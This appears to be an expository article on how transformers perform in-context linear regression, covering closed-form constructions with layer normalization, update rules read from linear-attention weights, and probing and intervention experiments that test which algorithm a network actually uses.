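### A closed-form solution in linear attention

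Two papers by Katsuyuki Hagiwara show that a network built from linear attention can't be assumed to run gradient descent once it includes layer normalization, the standard operation that divides each token's vector by its standard deviation. Linear attention by itself can implement gradient descent because it multiplies and adds, and gradient descent needs no other operations.

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, considers regression with one input and an intercept. The least-squares prediction at a query u is

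ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. The difficult part is dividing by V. A network with two layers and four numbers per token can do it as follows:

1. The first layer computes the two means and subtracts them from every input and label. A mask keeps the query out of the means.
2. In the second layer, one attention head computes C times the centred input, scaled down to a very small number c. Another writes V and −V into two other entries, so the vector is (V, c, −c, −V).
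3. The standard deviation of this vector is almost exactly V/√2, so layer normalization divides c by V, up to a constant.
4. The network adds the centred labels back, and the output layer restores the scale.

For example, when V = 4 and c = 0.006, the standard deviation is 2.83, and normalization divides c by it to give 0.0021 in one operation, without gradient descent. Doubling V to 8 halves the result.

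Similar attention layers can also run gradient descent. Hagiwara's earlier paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, gives a three-layer construction without normalization that takes two gradient steps when the prompt is long. So the attention mechanism does not determine the algorithm, and neither construction shows which algorithm training will produce. Constructions can also be much larger than trained networks. The closed-form ridge construction of Akyürek and colleagues needs a hidden size of order d², which is 256 for d = 16 before any constant factor, but trained networks came close to ridge-like solutions with a hidden size of 32.

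Hagiwara tested the closed-form construction by training ten small networks in each paper, with the OLS prediction as the target. If the second layer divides by V as in the construction, the reciprocal of the standard deviation used for normalization should vary with 1/V across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs in each paper. The table gives two runs from each paper.

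| Network | Run | Mean squared distance from OLS | Correlation with 1/V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 1 | 0.00072 | 0.91 |
| Without the mask | 8 | 0.00074 | 0.10 |
| With the mask | 5 | 0.000109 | 0.99 |
| With the mask | 10 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |

The first two networks have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, although their data and initial weights differed. Only one appears to divide by V in the proposed place, so accuracy did not reveal the mechanism. The other network's low correlation does not prove that it runs gradient descent, since it could divide by V elsewhere or use some other approximation.

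Even the best masked network did not follow the hand-built construction exactly. Hagiwara split its output into two parts and fitted each with terms such as C/V, ȳ and ȳ/V. The OLS formula has no ȳ/V term, but the term appeared in the two parts with coefficients of 0.72 and −0.72, so it cancelled. The total output fitted the OLS formula almost perfectly, which supports a closed-form account of that run. Hagiwara attributes the difference from the construction to the many equivalent ways linear attention can represent the same calculation.

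### Reading an update rule from the weights

For simple networks, researchers can sometimes work out the update that each layer performs. This is stronger evidence of which algorithm the network uses than fitting a readout to each layer and comparing its predictions with those of a list of algorithms, as Fu and colleagues did for Newton's method. A fitted readout can find a good prediction that the network never uses.

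In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention networks to fill in a hidden block of a low-rank matrix. Linear regression is a special case in which the visible blocks hold the inputs, their labels and the query, and the hidden block is the query's label. The researchers removed attention heads and simplified the weights while checking that the network remained accurate. In the basic setting, one head per layer was enough, and three numbers described each layer's effect.

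This gave an explicit update rule, which Lutz and colleagues then ran alongside the original networks. Across ten seeds, the normalized squared difference between the rule's activations and the networks' averaged less than 0.0006 at every layer. This is a stricter test than comparing final predictions, because a rule could match those without matching the activations at each layer.

The result also shows that some disputes about the algorithm are partly about names, since two descriptions can apply to the same steps. In the regression case, the rule is the GD++ update, which von Oswald and colleagues interpreted as preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues compare it with the Newton–Schulz method for inverting matrices and prove that it converges at a second-order rate.

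Their analysis also explains how a network with a sound algorithm could fail on unfamiliar prompts. The ideal rule divides by the square of the input block's largest singular value, but the network divides by a constant tuned to values typical of the training data. If a prompt has a singular value twice the typical size, the step meant to shrink it would roughly triple it. The mismatch would then come from the fixed constant, not from a different update.

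### Decoding and intervening on activations

Full transformers have softmax attention and nonlinear layers, so their weights rarely reduce to a short formula, and researchers more often train probes on the activations. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes that recovered Xᵀy and the OLS weights, but activations can contain a quantity that doesn't contribute to the output in the way a proposed algorithm requires.

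Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear case outside regression. They trained ten-layer transformers to find the digit at position D when a number N is written in base B. The answer is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B, so a natural algorithm would first compute the quotient N/Bᴰ. Linear probes on the activations at the token for D recovered this quotient with an R² of 0.96.

They then tested whether the output used the quotient from that token. While the network processed one prompt, they replaced the information that the output positions read from the token with information from another prompt:

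- If the second prompt differed only in N or only in B, no answer changed.
- If it differed only in D, 99.84% of the answers changed to the correct answer for the second prompt.

The output used only the digit position along this route, so it was not using the quotient, which depends on all three numbers. The experiment does not exclude every use of the quotient, but Darade and Thorat also found a small set of connections that preserved most of the accuracy, and in that set N, B and D mostly reached the output separately. The probes could recover much of the same information from untrained networks as from trained ones, so an untrained network is a useful control for regression probes too.

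Regression networks allow a similar test. Suppose that prompt A implies the weights (1, 0) and prompt B implies (0, 2). The experimenter runs prompt A but replaces its encoded weights with those from B. For the query (1, 1), the prediction should move from 1 to 2 if the network uses these weights. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) sets a similar standard for language models, treating a changed output as evidence that the model uses the encoded value only if the output moves towards the answer implied by the inserted value. Its strictest intervention alters only the directions that the probe reads.

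Existing interventions partly support the idea that transformers use encoded tasks. Gibson and colleagues swapped task information between sequences from different Markov chains, and the predictions followed the inserted task. In linear regression, *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) took an encoded task from a run with examples and inserted it into a run without them, but the encoded tasks in ordinary trained networks were noisy. Neither result distinguishes ridge regression from gradient descent, because both methods produce a weight vector that the network could encode.

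Intervening halfway through the calculation could give more specific evidence. If an error is added to the current weights, gradient descent reduces it at every later step. In the one-dimensional prompt above, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, each step leaves 47.5% of the error, so about 5% remains after four more steps. A network that computed the weights once and then only applied them would carry the whole error to the output. The intervention would therefore affect the two calculations differently even if their normal outputs were identical.

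The experimenter must still find where the network stores the weights. An intervention may have no effect because it targeted the wrong place or only one of several copies. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports failed attempts to control how a language model carries digits in addition. It treats these failures as evidence against the particular mechanisms tested, but not as evidence that the carry information is absent.

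A successful intervention can also be consistent with more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they computed simple logical functions, and found that several algorithms could pass the same causal tests on one network. Regression has a similar ambiguity because Newton's method started from M₀ = ηI produces the estimates that gradient descent reaches after 2, 4 and 8 steps. A test that examines only those estimates can't distinguish the two methods. To do that, an experimenter would have to intervene on something the methods don't share, such as Newton's running estimate of the inverse matrix.
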